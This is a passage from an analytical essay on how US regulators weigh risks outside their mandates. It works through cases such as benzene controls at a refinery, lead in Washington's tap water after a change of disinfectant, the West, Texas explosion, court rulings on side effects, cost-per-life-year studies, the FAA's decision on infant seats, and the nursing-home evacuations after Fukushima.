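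The study found that about five times as much benzene escaped from the docks where ships took on fuel as from wastewater. Controls at the docks would have cost about $6 million, but no federal rule required them. If both sets of controls captured the same share of benzene at their source, a dollar spent at the docks would have removed about 26 times as much as a dollar spent on wastewater. Across the whole refinery, the study identified ways to achieve nearly all of the required reductions for about a quarter of the cost.

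Amoco still had to install the wastewater controls. The company had an obvious interest in showing that EPA's rules were wasteful, and a study of one refinery cannot establish how common the problem was. But EPA took part in the study, and in 1995 it issued a national rule on emissions from loading ships. EPA had been responsible for both sources of benzene, so the relevant boundary was between two parts of its own work on air pollution.

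### Lead in Washington's tap water

In Washington, D.C., a change made to meet one EPA drinking-water rule contributed to a serious failure under another. Chlorine kills germs in water, but it reacts with natural organic matter to form by-products that may cause cancer. A 1998 rule tightened the limits on these by-products. In November 2000 the Washington Aqueduct, the Army Corps of Engineers operation that treats the city's water, switched to chloramine to protect the water in the pipes. Chloramine is a milder disinfectant that forms fewer of the regulated by-products.

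Many homes had lead service pipes. When the water was treated with chlorine, a coating of lead dioxide, which barely dissolves in water, had formed inside them. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant and could not maintain the coating, which changed into more soluble forms of lead. EPA's lead rule requires a utility to act if lead exceeds 15 parts per billion in more than 10% of the homes it samples. When the city's utility tested 6,118 homes in 2003, 4,075 exceeded that level. Most residents learned of the problem only from press reports in January 2004. Later research linked the episode to an increase in high blood lead levels among young children.

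EPA had written both rules under the same statute, and it supervised Washington's water directly instead of through a state agency. No limit on its mandate prevented it from considering lead. Few specialists understood the chemistry of the coating at the time, so even an agency that fully considered lead might not have predicted what happened. Divided responsibility may still have delayed the response, since the Aqueduct chose the treatment while a separate city utility tested the taps.

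In 2004 the Aqueduct adopted a fairly simple remedy. It began adding orthophosphate, which forms a new protective coating on lead, and lead levels fell over the following months. This let the Aqueduct keep using chloramine while protecting residents from both hazards. In 2007 EPA began requiring water systems to get approval before making a long-term change in treatment, so that officials could check its effect on lead.

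### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The company also stored anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that farmers use as fertiliser. The risk management plan it filed with the EPA covered a leak of this gas but not an explosion of ammonium nitrate.

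The plan reflected the list of substances in EPA's programme. Other bodies had some responsibility for ammonium nitrate, but for different purposes:

| Body | Ammonia gas | Ammonium nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | Required a plan for accidental releases | Did not require a plan, because the substance was not on its list |
| OSHA | Set storage standards to protect workers | Set storage standards to protect workers, within its rules on explosives |
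| Department of Homeland Security | Required large holders to report, to guard against attacks | Required large holders to report, to guard against theft and attacks |
| State and local emergency planners | Received the company's annual inventory | Received the company's annual inventory |
| Texas state chemist | Regulated its sale as fertiliser | Licensed its sale and checked sales security |

Several of these safeguards failed. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985, and the company had not reported its ammonium nitrate to Homeland Security. Emergency planners had the inventory, but firefighters could not learn from it how the material might behave in a fire. The company kept the fertiliser in wooden bins inside a wooden building without sprinklers, and Texas had no statewide fire code that would have prohibited this.

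OSHA had storage standards, so the danger to workers was not strictly a regulatory gap. The danger to neighbours was closer to one, because no federal agency required the company to plan for an explosion that could reach nearby homes, a school and a nursing home. But EPA could have required such a plan without a new statute, because Congress had given it the power to add substances to its list. EPA revised the programme in 2017 and again in 2024 but did not add ammonium nitrate to the list either time.

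The disaster shows how a list of regulated chemicals can make displacement possible. A dealer who replaced ammonia gas with ammonium nitrate could escape EPA's planning requirement while keeping enough explosive material on site to destroy the neighbourhood. Nothing suggests that the company stocked ammonium nitrate to avoid the rules on ammonia, so the disaster is not evidence that displacement occurred.

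## Which outside risks the law lets an agency count

EPA was free to add ammonium nitrate to its list, but agencies do not always have that choice. A statute may require an agency to count a side effect of its rules, allow it to do so, or forbid it from doing so.

### Executive Order 12866

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, still sets out how federal agencies should plan and analyse their rules. Under the text in Regulation Writers' *Executive Order 12866* (2025), an agency setting its priorities must consider the risks of substances or activities "within its jurisdiction". Its annual plan must compare the risk behind each planned rule with other risks in that jurisdiction. The order does not require an agency to consider whether a larger risk lies outside its jurisdiction.

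Once an agency has chosen a problem, the order says it should assess all the costs and benefits of the possible rules, including effects on health, safety and the environment, and choose the rule with the greatest net benefit unless a statute requires something else. The NRC could decide to work on reactor cooling without considering coal, but should then count any extra coal smoke that its cooling rule caused. The order cannot override a statute, and nobody can enforce it in court.

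The narrow wording on priorities may matter because some of the largest gains require moving money across jurisdictions. In the early 1990s John Graham and Tammy Tengs studied 185 life-saving measures that together cost $21.4 billion a year and prevented 56,700 early deaths. According to the Congressional Research Service, they concluded that the same money could save about twice as many lives if it all went to the most efficient measures. But an agency that drops an expensive rule cannot send the savings elsewhere. At a 1997 hearing on EPA's proposed air quality standards, a congressman argued that $8 billion spent on mammograms would do far more good. EPA had no power to buy mammograms, and without the standards, companies would have kept the money they saved.

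President Trump has kept Executive Order 12866 in use, and the White House's list of *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* includes a rule it received on 20 August 2026. But he has changed much of what surrounds the order. Executive Order 14215, in the Federal Register (2025), rewrote the definition of "agency" that had exempted the NRC and other independent regulators from most of the order. He also revoked President Biden's 2023 changes to regulatory review, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. A further order requires agencies to eliminate ten existing rules for each new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). In October 2025 the White House office that reviews rules encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of analyses of their effects. An agency that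 follows this advice may never estimate the side effects of a repeal.

### Ozone as a shield against sunlight

Ozone near the ground damages the lungs, but it also blocks some of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1997 EPA tightened its ozone standard to 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. Opponents submitted studies suggesting that less ground-level ozone would mean more skin cancer and cataracts. EPA gave these studies no weight, arguing that the Clean Air Act concerned only a pollutant's harmful effects.

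The D.C. Circuit (1999) rejected that argument in *American Trucking Associations v. EPA*. The act requires EPA to base its standards on "all identifiable effects" of a pollutant in the air, and the judges saw no reason to exclude beneficial ones. They thought it "bizarre" that a law meant to improve health would limit EPA to half of a substance's health effects. EPA also objected that the shielding effect was hard to quantify, but it had regulated some of ozone's harms without quantifying them, so the judges refused to let it demand better evidence for benefits.

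Some opponents also argued that the cost of the standards might harm people's health. The court rejected this argument because such harm would come from the cost of compliance, not from the pollutants in the air. The statute therefore required EPA to count skin cancer caused by clearer air but did not allow it to count illness caused by job losses from compliance costs.

EPA answered the court in *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2003) and left the standard at 0.08. It judged the link to ultraviolet exposure too uncertain to justify weaker protection, and the likely effect on health very small. It weighed this against the harm from breathing ozone, estimating that a standard of 0.09 would raise the number of active children with worrying exposures in nine cities from about 100,000 to more than 300,000.

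EPA kept the same standard after the court forced it to consider an effect it had refused to consider. This suggests that the agency's reading of the law was not the reason the standard was strict. The evidence is weak, though, because an agency that gave a tiny effect its full weight would also have kept the standard. The size of the effect was also disputed. Lutter and Gruenspecht, who had worked on the 1997 standards at the White House budget office and the Department of Energy, thought the standard's respiratory benefits were modest. If they were right, a smaller loss of shielding would have been enough to cancel those benefits.

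### Asbestos substitutes, smaller cars and tap water

Courts have also faulted agencies for overlooking how people will respond to a rule. In 1989 EPA banned most asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), partly because EPA had not evaluated the dangers of the substitutes. Brakes without asbestos might work less well, and some replacement materials might cause cancer. The court said EPA had to consider a substitute's dangers once someone presented credible evidence of them, though it did not have to test every substitute. EPA therefore had to consider brake safety, even though another agency, NHTSA, regulates it.

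Sunstein thought the way EPA treats substitutes should depend on the product. The government could study the safety of existing brake linings at once. Other uses had no substitute yet, but EPA could reasonably expect a ban to push companies to invent one, and could evaluate it when it appeared.

The ruling shows how a duty to count side effects can make it harder for an agency to regulate. EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under the same section until 2019. The court's requirement that EPA choose the least burdensome adequate rule was probably the greater obstacle, but each additional risk an agency must examine also gives its opponents something else to challenge.

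*Competitive Enterprise Institute v. NHTSA* (1992) involved a trade-off inside one agency, since NHTSA regulates both fuel economy and crash safety. It had refused to relax the 27.5 miles-per-gallon standard for 1990 cars, and denied that the standard would cost lives by encouraging people into smaller ones. The D.C. Circuit found its reasoning evasive and sent the decision back. The judges required NHTSA only to admit the trade-off if there was one, not to lower the standard. NHTSA reconsidered and changed its explanation but kept the standard, as happened with ozone, and the court upheld the decision in 1995.

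Congress imposed a duty of this kind in its 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act. When EPA proposes a limit on a contaminant, it must publish an analysis of any increase in health risk that compliance may cause and of the benefit of removing other contaminants along with the target. A separate clause lets EPA depart from the strictest feasible limit if the treatment needed to meet it would make the water more dangerous in another way. EPA must then choose the limit that minimises the overall risk.

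This second power covers only risks from drinking water. If a treatment process released a toxic gas around a waterworks, EPA would have to include the gas in its analysis but could not use this clause to relax the limit. The duty to analyse also depends on somebody foreseeing the problem. EPA issued its rule on disinfection by-products in 1998, two years after the amendments, and Washington's change of disinfectant still released lead from the pipes.

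### Effects an agency cannot prevent

The D.C. Circuit read the National Environmental Policy Act broadly in the *Calvert Cliffs* case, but the Supreme Court has since narrowed the range of effects the act requires agencies to consider.

In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the agency that regulates truck safety was writing rules for Mexican trucks, which the president had decided to admit to American roads. It estimated the pollution from its extra roadside inspections but not the exhaust from the trucks. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted this. The agency had to register any Mexican carrier that met the safety rules, so it could not have kept the trucks out however much they polluted. Because it had no power to prevent their exhaust, the Court did not consider the agency a legal cause of it.

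*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) went further. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Its environmental study ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not fully examine the extra drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court held that the act did not require the Board to do so, because the oil wells and refineries were separate projects over which it had no authority. The Court also told lower courts to defer to an agency's reasonable decision about how far an environmental study should reach.

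The truck agency could do nothing about the exhaust, so studying it would not have helped with that decision. The Board could refuse permission for the railway, and without the line there would probably have been less drilling. Three justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason: they thought the law barred the Board from rejecting the railway because of what others would do with the oil, which would make the case much like the one about trucks. The majority's reasoning lets an agency end its analysis at the edge of its jurisdiction, even where its decision affects what happens beyond it. But the ruling concerns only what the environmental policy act requires. An agency can presumably still choose to study such effects, and its own statute determines whether it may act on the results.

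### Sunstein's default and the objections to it

Many statutes do not make clear whether an agency may act on a side effect. Sunstein proposed that, in these cases, courts should assume an agency may minimise the total risk to life and health unless Congress has clearly forbidden it. He reasoned that Congress seldom means to require a rule that does net harm, and that the agency knows better than a judge whether it can study the trade-off without seriously impairing its programme. He also wanted courts to strike down rules that raised total risk.

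His reading of the main statutes in 1996 shows where the default would have made a difference:

| Law | Could the agency weigh side effects? |
|---|---|
| Delaney Clause on carcinogens in food | No, according to the courts |
| Workplace safety act, toxic substances | Probably not |
| Workplace safety act, other hazards | Yes |
| Pesticide law | Yes |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Yes |
| Technology standards for air and water pollution | Yes |

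Under the Delaney Clause, the Food and Drug Administration could not consider whether banning a slightly carcinogenic food would lead people to eat something worse for their hearts. Sunstein thought that even here an agency should have been able to depart from the literal wording if it had convincing evidence that following it would do more harm than good.

The Supreme Court has since moved some way towards this view. Justice Breyer argued in a separate opinion in 2001 that a rule likely to harm health more than it helps cannot be "requisite to protect the public health", the Clean Air Act's test for air quality standards. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a majority held that EPA had to consider cost before deciding whether it was "appropriate" to regulate toxic emissions from power plants. The majority counted any disadvantage as a cost, including harm to health from the control equipment. But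 the Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets air quality standards, so what an agency may count still depends on the wording of each statute.

Congress may have had good reasons for a narrow rule. For example, the NRC has little expertise in acid rain, and Congress may prefer it to concentrate on reactors while EPA deals with coal. Sunstein took this objection seriously but found no evidence that agencies systematically respond to the side effects of each other's rules.

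The idea that "richer is safer" raises another problem. People with less money tend to die younger, so an expensive rule might cause deaths by making people poorer. If those deaths count as a side effect, the default of letting agencies consider side effects would bring cost into statutes that exclude it. Sunstein accepted that researchers disagreed about the link between a rule's cost and deaths. In the ozone case, the D.C. Circuit avoided the problem by separating the effects of the pollutant from the effects of the expense. This distinction is workable, but it leaves out some real harm.

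Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, criticized risk tradeoff analysis for looking for the harmful side effects of regulation and ignoring the beneficial ones. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for example, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. They argued that agencies missed both kinds of side effect because of tunnel vision. But courts and the White House then reviewed the rules in ways that gave opponents more opportunity to object, so the harmful side effects received more attention. Their account is nearly the reverse of Abdukadirov's claim that agencies count the beneficial side effects and overlook the harmful ones. Both could be right about different stages, since an agency wants to defend its rule and opponents want to defeat it. Sunstein's default refers to total risk, so it would include both kinds of effect, but only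 if somebody presented evidence for each.

The default has also lost some of its legal support. Sunstein relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024. An agency that wants to weigh an outside risk now has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. A judge could still use the default to decide which reading is best.

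### Chemical evaluations before and after

Changing what an agency may count can abruptly change its decisions. *Risk Assessment & Cost Contamination* (Jacewicz, 2020) describes how two wildlife agencies listed endangered species without regard to cost until 1978, when Congress made them consider it at one stage of the process. The agencies then stopped listing species altogether, and Congress had to amend the law again in 1982 to keep cost out of the listing decision. The closest thing to a before-and-after test for outside risks, rather than cost, comes from the Toxic Substances Control Act.

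Congress rewrote the act in 2016. EPA must now first decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk" in the ways people make, use and dispose of it. If so, EPA must write a rule to remove that risk, and it considers costs and substitutes at that stage.

In 2018 EPA narrowed its evaluations of the first ten chemicals, leaving out many exposures through air, drinking water and waste and arguing that other statutes covered them. EPA administers those statutes too, so the boundary lay between its own programmes, as it did with benzene at the Yorktown refinery. The other programmes did not always provide much protection. For example, EPA had no national drinking-water limit for 1,4-dioxane, a probable carcinogen used as a solvent and also formed as a by-product of making some detergents and plastics.

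EPA's 2020 evaluation of 1,4-dioxane found an unreasonable risk to workers in 13 of 24 uses but none to the general public. EPA had considered people who swam in contaminated water but not people who drank it. In November 2024 it published a supplement that added drinking water, air near factories and more of the 1,4-dioxane produced as a byproduct. The supplement found an unreasonable risk to people whose drinking water comes from rivers and lakes that receive industrial discharges.

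The first evaluation could not have found this risk because EPA had not looked for it. But scope may not explain every difference between that evaluation and the supplement, because the supplement covered more sources of the chemical as well as more routes of exposure, and a new administration with a different view of the statute had taken office. The finding required EPA to propose a rule within a year and complete it within two, but did not itself remove any of the chemical from the water.

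In 2017 EPA planned to evaluate the risks of trichloroethylene, a cancer-causing solvent used to remove grease, through to its disposal, but a year later it dropped disposal and outdoor air from the evaluation. Jacewicz contrasts this with Johnson County, Indiana, where doctors had diagnosed cancer in at least 68 children over a decade and parents blamed trichloroethylene leaking from an old industrial site. State officials did not consider the cases a cluster that needed further investigation. Jacewicz suspects that EPA expected regulation to be expensive and narrowed its evaluation to avoid admitting the risk. Her evidence is circumstantial, and an agency that sincerely trusted its other programmes to control these exposures would also have left them out.

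The omission mattered less here because EPA still found an unreasonable risk in 52 of the 54 uses. In December 2024 it issued a rule to ban them all, with long phase-outs for some. In 2025, however, it repeatedly postponed the safety conditions for certain exempted uses. A ban protects a factory's neighbours from future releases whether or not the agency counted their exposure. Leaving out an exposure matters more when the remaining exposures look tolerable, as they did for the public in the first evaluation of 1,4-dioxane.

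The legal limits on what EPA may leave out of a chemical's evaluation have changed several times. In *Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families v. EPA* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that EPA could not ignore products that remain in use after their manufacture has stopped, such as asbestos insulation in old buildings. It did allow EPA to leave out waste that had already been disposed of, which might well include the plume in Indiana. The court did not decide whether EPA could leave out exposures covered by other statutes, but in May 2024 EPA issued a rule requiring its evaluations to include them. In September 2025, under President Trump, EPA proposed to regain discretion over which uses and exposures to evaluate, which would allow it to leave out drinking water again.

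### Fine particles and the mercury rule

Equipment that removes mercury and other toxic substances from a power plant's exhaust also reduces fine particles, which contribute to heart and lung disease. In 2011 EPA estimated that its mercury rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and produce $37 billion to $90 billion in benefits, nearly all from fewer particles. The benefits it could value from less mercury were only $4 million to $6 million. The total benefits were about four to nine times the cost, but the cost was at least 1,600 times the mercury benefits alone. The mercury figure was certainly too low, since it covered only lost IQ among children whose families ate freshwater fish they had caught.

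Fine particles fall within EPA's mandate, because it sets national standards for them under the same act. Critics of the mercury rule argued that Congress had created a separate programme for particles, with its own procedures, and that EPA should not use the rule to bypass that programme. The rule's defenders replied that a prevented death is worth the same under any section of the act. Leaving out the particles would also distort the comparison of costs and benefits, because the $9.6 billion paid for both improvements. The Supreme Court noted the issue in *Michigan v. EPA* but did not decide it.

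EPA's position has changed with the administration, although Congress has not changed the relevant statutory wording. In 2020 EPA gave the particle benefits little weight and concluded that it was not "appropriate and necessary" to regulate toxic emissions from these power plants. That December it required its analyses of major air rules to report such benefits separately. Under President Biden, EPA withdrew the reporting rule in 2021 and reversed its conclusion about the plants in 2023.

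In January 2026 EPA went further than it had in 2020. When it issued limits on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, it put a dollar value on the costs to industry but not on the health benefits of lower fine-particle and ozone pollution. It argued that its earlier estimates of those benefits had implied more certainty than the science supported. Under White House guidance from 2003, which President Trump reinstated in 2025, agencies should consider important ancillary benefits and countervailing risks, but may describe in words the effects that they cannot value. EPA can therefore mention the avoided illness in its text but count it as zero in the total that officials compare with the cost.

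## How far agencies ignore outside risks in practice

An agency that is legally allowed to consider an outside risk can still ignore it. Researchers have studied what agencies do by comparing how much different regulators spend to save a life and by examining decisions in which a measure against one danger exposed people to another.

### What regulators spend to save a year of life

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, gathered published estimates for 587 measures, ranging from vaccinations to emission controls, and worked out what each cost per year of life saved. The medians for five regulators differed by a factor of more than 300:

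| Agency | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | $23,000 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | $68,000 |
| NHTSA | $78,000 |
| OSHA | $88,000 |
| EPA | $7,600,000 |

These figures suggest that moving money from toxic chemicals to accident prevention would save many lives. In 1996 Tengs and John Graham used the 185 measures described in the last section to estimate that the same money could save another 60,200 people a year, according to *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling 2002). Graham called the loss of these lives "statistical murder".

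Even accurate figures of this kind would be weak evidence that agencies ignore outside risks. EPA could spend $7.6 million per year of life saved by controlling a toxic chemical without making any other danger worse. The medians show that the country spends more to save a year of life in some fields than in others, which could happen even if every agency studied all the side effects of its own rules.

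Most of the possible gain also lay outside regulation. In *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a free-market think tank, Tengs looked at the 139 government regulations among the 185 measures. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective regulations would have raised the years of life saved from 94,000 to 211,000. That gain of 117,000 years is less than a fifth of the 638,000 available across all 185 measures. Less than 2% of the potential gain could come from moving EPA's resources among its own programmes, while more than half lay in medicine. For example, only about 80% of pregnant smokers were getting a doctor's advice to quit, although the advice saved more money than it cost.

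Differences between statutes explain part of the spread. NHTSA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission weigh costs when they set standards. But 50 of the 90 EPA measures in the 1996 study came under a single provision on hazardous air pollutants, which from 1987 required EPA to decide what level of risk was acceptable before it considered cost. An agency with that requirement will probably adopt more expensive rules, even if its officials think broadly about risk. Cost tests don't explain the whole spread, because another 31 of the measures were bans on asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which did require EPA to weigh costs.

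The researchers' way of counting benefits also made EPA look worse, because it reduced the value of future years of life by 5% for each year of delay. A year of life saved 20 years from now therefore counted as 0.38 of a year, which makes a measure against a slow-developing cancer look about 2.7 times as expensive. This explains only a small part of the hundredfold difference between EPA and NHTSA. The studies also left out non-fatal illness, damage to wildlife and any deaths that analysts could not quantify, and nobody knows how much these omissions matter.

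### Measures that never took effect

Heinzerling, a law professor, found that EPA had implemented only 11 of its 90 measures in the 1996 study. Yet Tengs told the Senate that the study had counted only 20 of its 185 measures as entirely unimplemented. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 of the other 79 EPA measures as partly or fully in force, and "reallocated" money that nobody was spending on them.

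Tengs answered that experts the researchers had interviewed thought companies might have adopted some of these controls without a rule. Heinzerling thought this unlikely, because the controls were very expensive and mostly benefited people other than the companies paying for them.

Heinzerling was not neutral, since her article grew out of testimony against Graham's appointment to head the White House office that reviews regulations. But Tengs's own report for the NCPA supports her on one point. In 1997 it described a ban on asbestos in brake blocks as "current practice", six years after an appeals court had overturned the ban.

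Including measures that were never implemented also distorts the comparison between agencies. The most expensive measure in the 1995 study was a control on chloroform from paper mills, at $99 billion per year of life saved, and EPA had never proposed it. EPA rejected many other measures because their costs seemed to exceed their benefits. A median that includes all these measures reflects what analysts had studied and is little evidence of what EPA was willing to make companies spend. The 1996 study also listed some measures more than once, including five entries for radiation controls at phosphorus plants.

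Part of Tengs's finding still holds, since regulators had clearly missed some inexpensive ways to save years of life. EPA adopted a rule on benzene from waste operations that cost $19 million per year of life saved, while OSHA considered but did not adopt a standard for work at power stations that would have cost $59,000 per year of life saved. But neither example shows that an agency ignored a danger that its own rule had created.

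### Child seats on aircraft

Child seats on aircraft provide a more direct test of whether agencies ignore risks outside their mandate. The FAA, which regulates aviation safety, allows children under two to fly on an adult's lap. Requiring child seats would protect them better in a crash, but their parents would usually have to buy another ticket, and some families would drive instead. According to a figure cited by Abdukadirov, the risk of death per mile is 8.9 times greater by car than by air.

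The FAA has no jurisdiction over cars, yet it made road deaths its main argument against requiring child safety seats for infants on planes. In a 1995 report to Congress, it estimated that a requirement would save about five infants in aircraft over ten years but lead to roughly 80 more road deaths. In August 2005 it decided against a requirement, arguing that the price of the extra tickets would put too many families at risk by leading them to drive.

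In 2003, the child health researchers Newman, Johnston and Grossman published an independent estimate that a requirement would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes, close to the FAA's figure. Extra road deaths would cancel that benefit if more than about 5% to 10% of the affected families switched to driving. Even if nobody switched, each dollar added to the cost of a family's round trip would add about $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. At $200 a trip, that is almost $1.3 billion per death prevented.

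The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot write rules, had urged the FAA to require the seats. The board objected that airlines must secure everyone else on board, and even the luggage, during take-off and landing. It also doubted the prediction about road deaths, because its staff had found no clear rise in such deaths when air travel fell.

National statistics can't settle that dispute. The FAA's estimate amounts to about eight extra deaths a year, too few to detect when more than 40,000 people were dying on American roads annually. The FAA's case also depended on an assumption about how families would respond to higher fares, which nobody had observed under such a rule.

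The FAA's decision disproves the claim that agencies always ignore outside risks. It doesn't show how much weight the FAA gave to road deaths, because an agency that gave them none could still have had good reason to reject the rule based on cost alone.

The Transportation Security Administration faced a similar trade-off when its airport screening led some passengers to drive. Abdukadirov believes the agency overlooked the resulting road deaths. In 2002 both it and the FAA belonged to the Department of Transportation, which was also responsible for road safety through NHTSA, so that shared responsibility cannot explain why they behaved differently. The reason may instead be that road deaths gave the FAA another reason to avoid an expensive rule, whereas they would have given the security agency a reason to do less of its main job.

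### The evacuation of nursing homes near Fukushima

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, many elderly people died following an evacuation meant partly to protect them from radiation. In *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation ... Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) studied three nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma, 20 to 30 kilometres from the plant. They estimated how many days of life expectancy people would lose to evacuation and how many to radiation, and compared the two. Their control group was two homes in nearby Soma that had been through the earthquake and tsunami but did not evacuate.

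In the 90 days after the disaster, the adjusted survival rate fell by about 21 percentage points in the evacuated homes and by about 8 points in the others. The estimates below are totals for each group. The evacuation estimate covers the 191 residents, and the radiation estimates also include 184 staff.

| Scenario | Cause of the loss | Days of life expectancy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation on 22 March, as happened | Evacuation | 11,000 |
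| Planned evacuation on 20 June | Radiation | 27 |
| No evacuation, 20 millisieverts in the first year | Radiation | 1,100 |
| No evacuation, 100 millisieverts in the first year | Radiation | 5,800 |

The evacuation shortened residents' life expectancy by about 58 days on average. In total, it did almost twice as much harm as the researchers expected from a radiation dose of 100 millisieverts, 100 times the ICRP's yearly limit for the public.

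The figure of 27 days may make waiting look better than it was, because it covers only radiation and leaves out the risk that the homes could not have cared for their residents properly until June. They left partly because they were short of medical supplies, and staying without drugs might also have killed people. The homes in Soma may not have faced the same shortages.

No agency ordered the nursing homes in Minamisoma to leave. *Factors Associated with Nurses' Intention to Leave Their Jobs ...* describes how the governor of Fukushima first told people within 2 kilometres of the nuclear plant to evacuate. The prime minister, as head of the emergency headquarters, then ordered the evacuation of a larger area, soon extended to 20 kilometres. Between 20 and 30 kilometres, the government told people to stay indoors and made evacuation voluntary. The nursing homes decided to leave within two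 weeks because of the shortages, fear of radiation and worry that the plant was still unstable.

A narrow mandate is a poor explanation for the deaths of nursing home residents evacuated after the Fukushima accident, because nursing homes are responsible for their residents' general welfare and a prime minister is responsible for much more than radiation. Haste and poor preparation fit the evidence better. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) reports that the overall death rate at five Minamisoma homes rose to 2.68 times its earlier level. The distance travelled made no clear difference, but the first move was about twice as deadly as later ones.

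Three of the homes evacuated without government help. The places that took them in were unprepared, so residents had only simple floor mattresses, and medical supplies stopped for three days. Another home had government support, suitable vehicles and its own medical service, and its death rate did not clearly rise. A fifth home also had government support and suitable vehicles, but its death rate, adjusted for age, sex and care needs, more than doubled. Its manager thought the move had been harder on its residents, who were often in and out of hospital. Good organisation may have helped, but five homes are too few to show how much.

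In 2006, 54 of Fukushima's 59 municipalities reported having an evacuation strategy, which was supposed to include support at the places receiving evacuees. Even so, some homes evacuated without coordinating with the prefectural government.

The government's later evacuation orders are closer to being an example of a narrow mandate. In April 2011 it told people to leave other areas where they would receive at least 20 millisieverts of radiation in a year. Murakami and colleagues trace this threshold to ICRP limits for radiation workers, which relied mainly on judgments about how much risk was acceptable. The threshold was not based on comparing the risk from radiation with the risk of moving frail people. But the ICRP also asks governments to weigh the side effects of emergency measures, so its advice did not prevent Japan from making that comparison.

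### Whether analysts look harder for harm than for benefit

The child-seat and Fukushima cases both concern harm done by protective measures. Rascoff and Revesz argue that choosing such examples makes regulation look worse than it is. They see no good reason why side effects should be harmful more often than helpful. Limits on greenhouse gases, for example, also reduce ordinary air pollution. They cite several bills introduced in Congress between 1995 and 1999 that would have made agencies report "substitution risks", the new dangers a rule might create. The clauses they quote would not have required agencies to report helpful side effects.

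They also sort alleged trade-offs by how directly the rule causes the harm. An airbag that strikes a child harms the child directly. A ban on one chemical causes harm less directly, if companies replace it with another dangerous one. A safety device may also have a "lulling effect", in which people take less care because they feel protected. They use "health-health tradeoff" for the "richer is safer" argument about the cost of rules. They seriously doubt the methods used to support claims about lulling effects and health-health tradeoffs.

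Combining two doubtful estimates can make a trade-off look enormous. Abdukadirov cites the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who estimated that a rule costing more than $17 million to $21 million per life saved causes more deaths than it prevents by reducing people's incomes. Tengs assumed that preventing an early death saves 10 to 20 discounted years of life, so the median cost of EPA measures, $7.6 million per year of life saved, becomes $76 million to $152 million per life. By Keeney's estimate, the typical EPA measure would cause roughly four to nine deaths for each one it prevented. But EPA never adopted most of those measures, and researchers disagree about how far lower incomes cause early deaths.

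Other alleged trade-offs also turn out to be smaller when researchers examine them. Wiener thought the injury rate among clean-up crews overstated the harm, and EPA judged the extra ultraviolet exposure from lower ozone to be very small, though critics of its standard disputed this. The deaths from the Fukushima evacuation, by contrast, remain a serious harm even after comparison with nursing homes that did not evacuate.

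Abdukadirov replies that agencies already count ancillary benefits, and EPA's 2011 estimate for its mercury rule is consistent with this. He also expects countervailing risks to matter more as agencies reduce their target risks, because the remaining gains will be smaller. But he acknowledges that no study has measured how often regulators face such trade-offs. Without such a count, neither he nor Rascoff and Revesz can show that their examples are typical.

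Risk trade-off analysis is not inherently anti-regulatory. Wiener also applies it to government actions that conservatives often support, such as police chases, which killed 39 people in California in 1994, including 12 bystanders. Rascoff and Revesz accept that regulators should study harmful side effects, as long as they study beneficial ones too. They want agencies to study both when first writing a rule, because they doubt that the courts or the White House will correct the imbalance later.

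### Ignoring, discounting and selective counting

Agencies sometimes consider risks outside their mandates, as the FAA did when it counted road deaths. Some statutes bar agencies from considering such risks, but these bars cannot explain how agencies behave in general. EPA's evaluation of 1,4-dioxane suggests that an agency's findings can change when it widens the scope of what it examines, but EPA itself had chosen the narrower scope in that case.

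It is more plausible that agencies generally discount outside risks than that they ignore them entirely. Discounting fits what is known about officials' incentives, but none of the studies above measures how much less weight an agency gives to a death outside its mandate than to one within it. Studies of pollution displacement show where the pollution went, but not how much weight regulators gave it. A good test needs a series of similar decisions, and hydropower licensing comes closer to providing one.

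The cases fit a fourth possibility at least as well, that agencies count outside effects selectively. The FAA counted road deaths when they supported its decision not to regulate. EPA counted the benefits of reducing fine particles when it wanted to limit mercury, and gave them little weight in 2020, when its leaders wanted to reverse the earlier decision. The particles were within EPA's mandate, so agencies can be tempted to count selectively inside their mandate as well as outside it. If agencies behave this way, the weight *w* varies, rising when counting the other risk supports the choice an agency already prefers.

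Decisions in which an outside risk counted against an agency's preferred choice would be the most revealing. The ozone and fuel economy cases come close, although the neglected risks were partly or wholly within the agencies' own mandates. In both cases, a court told the agency to consider the side effect, and the agency then kept its standard. Each agency may have already made up its mind, or it may have honestly found the effect small.

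## What happens when one agency has many goals

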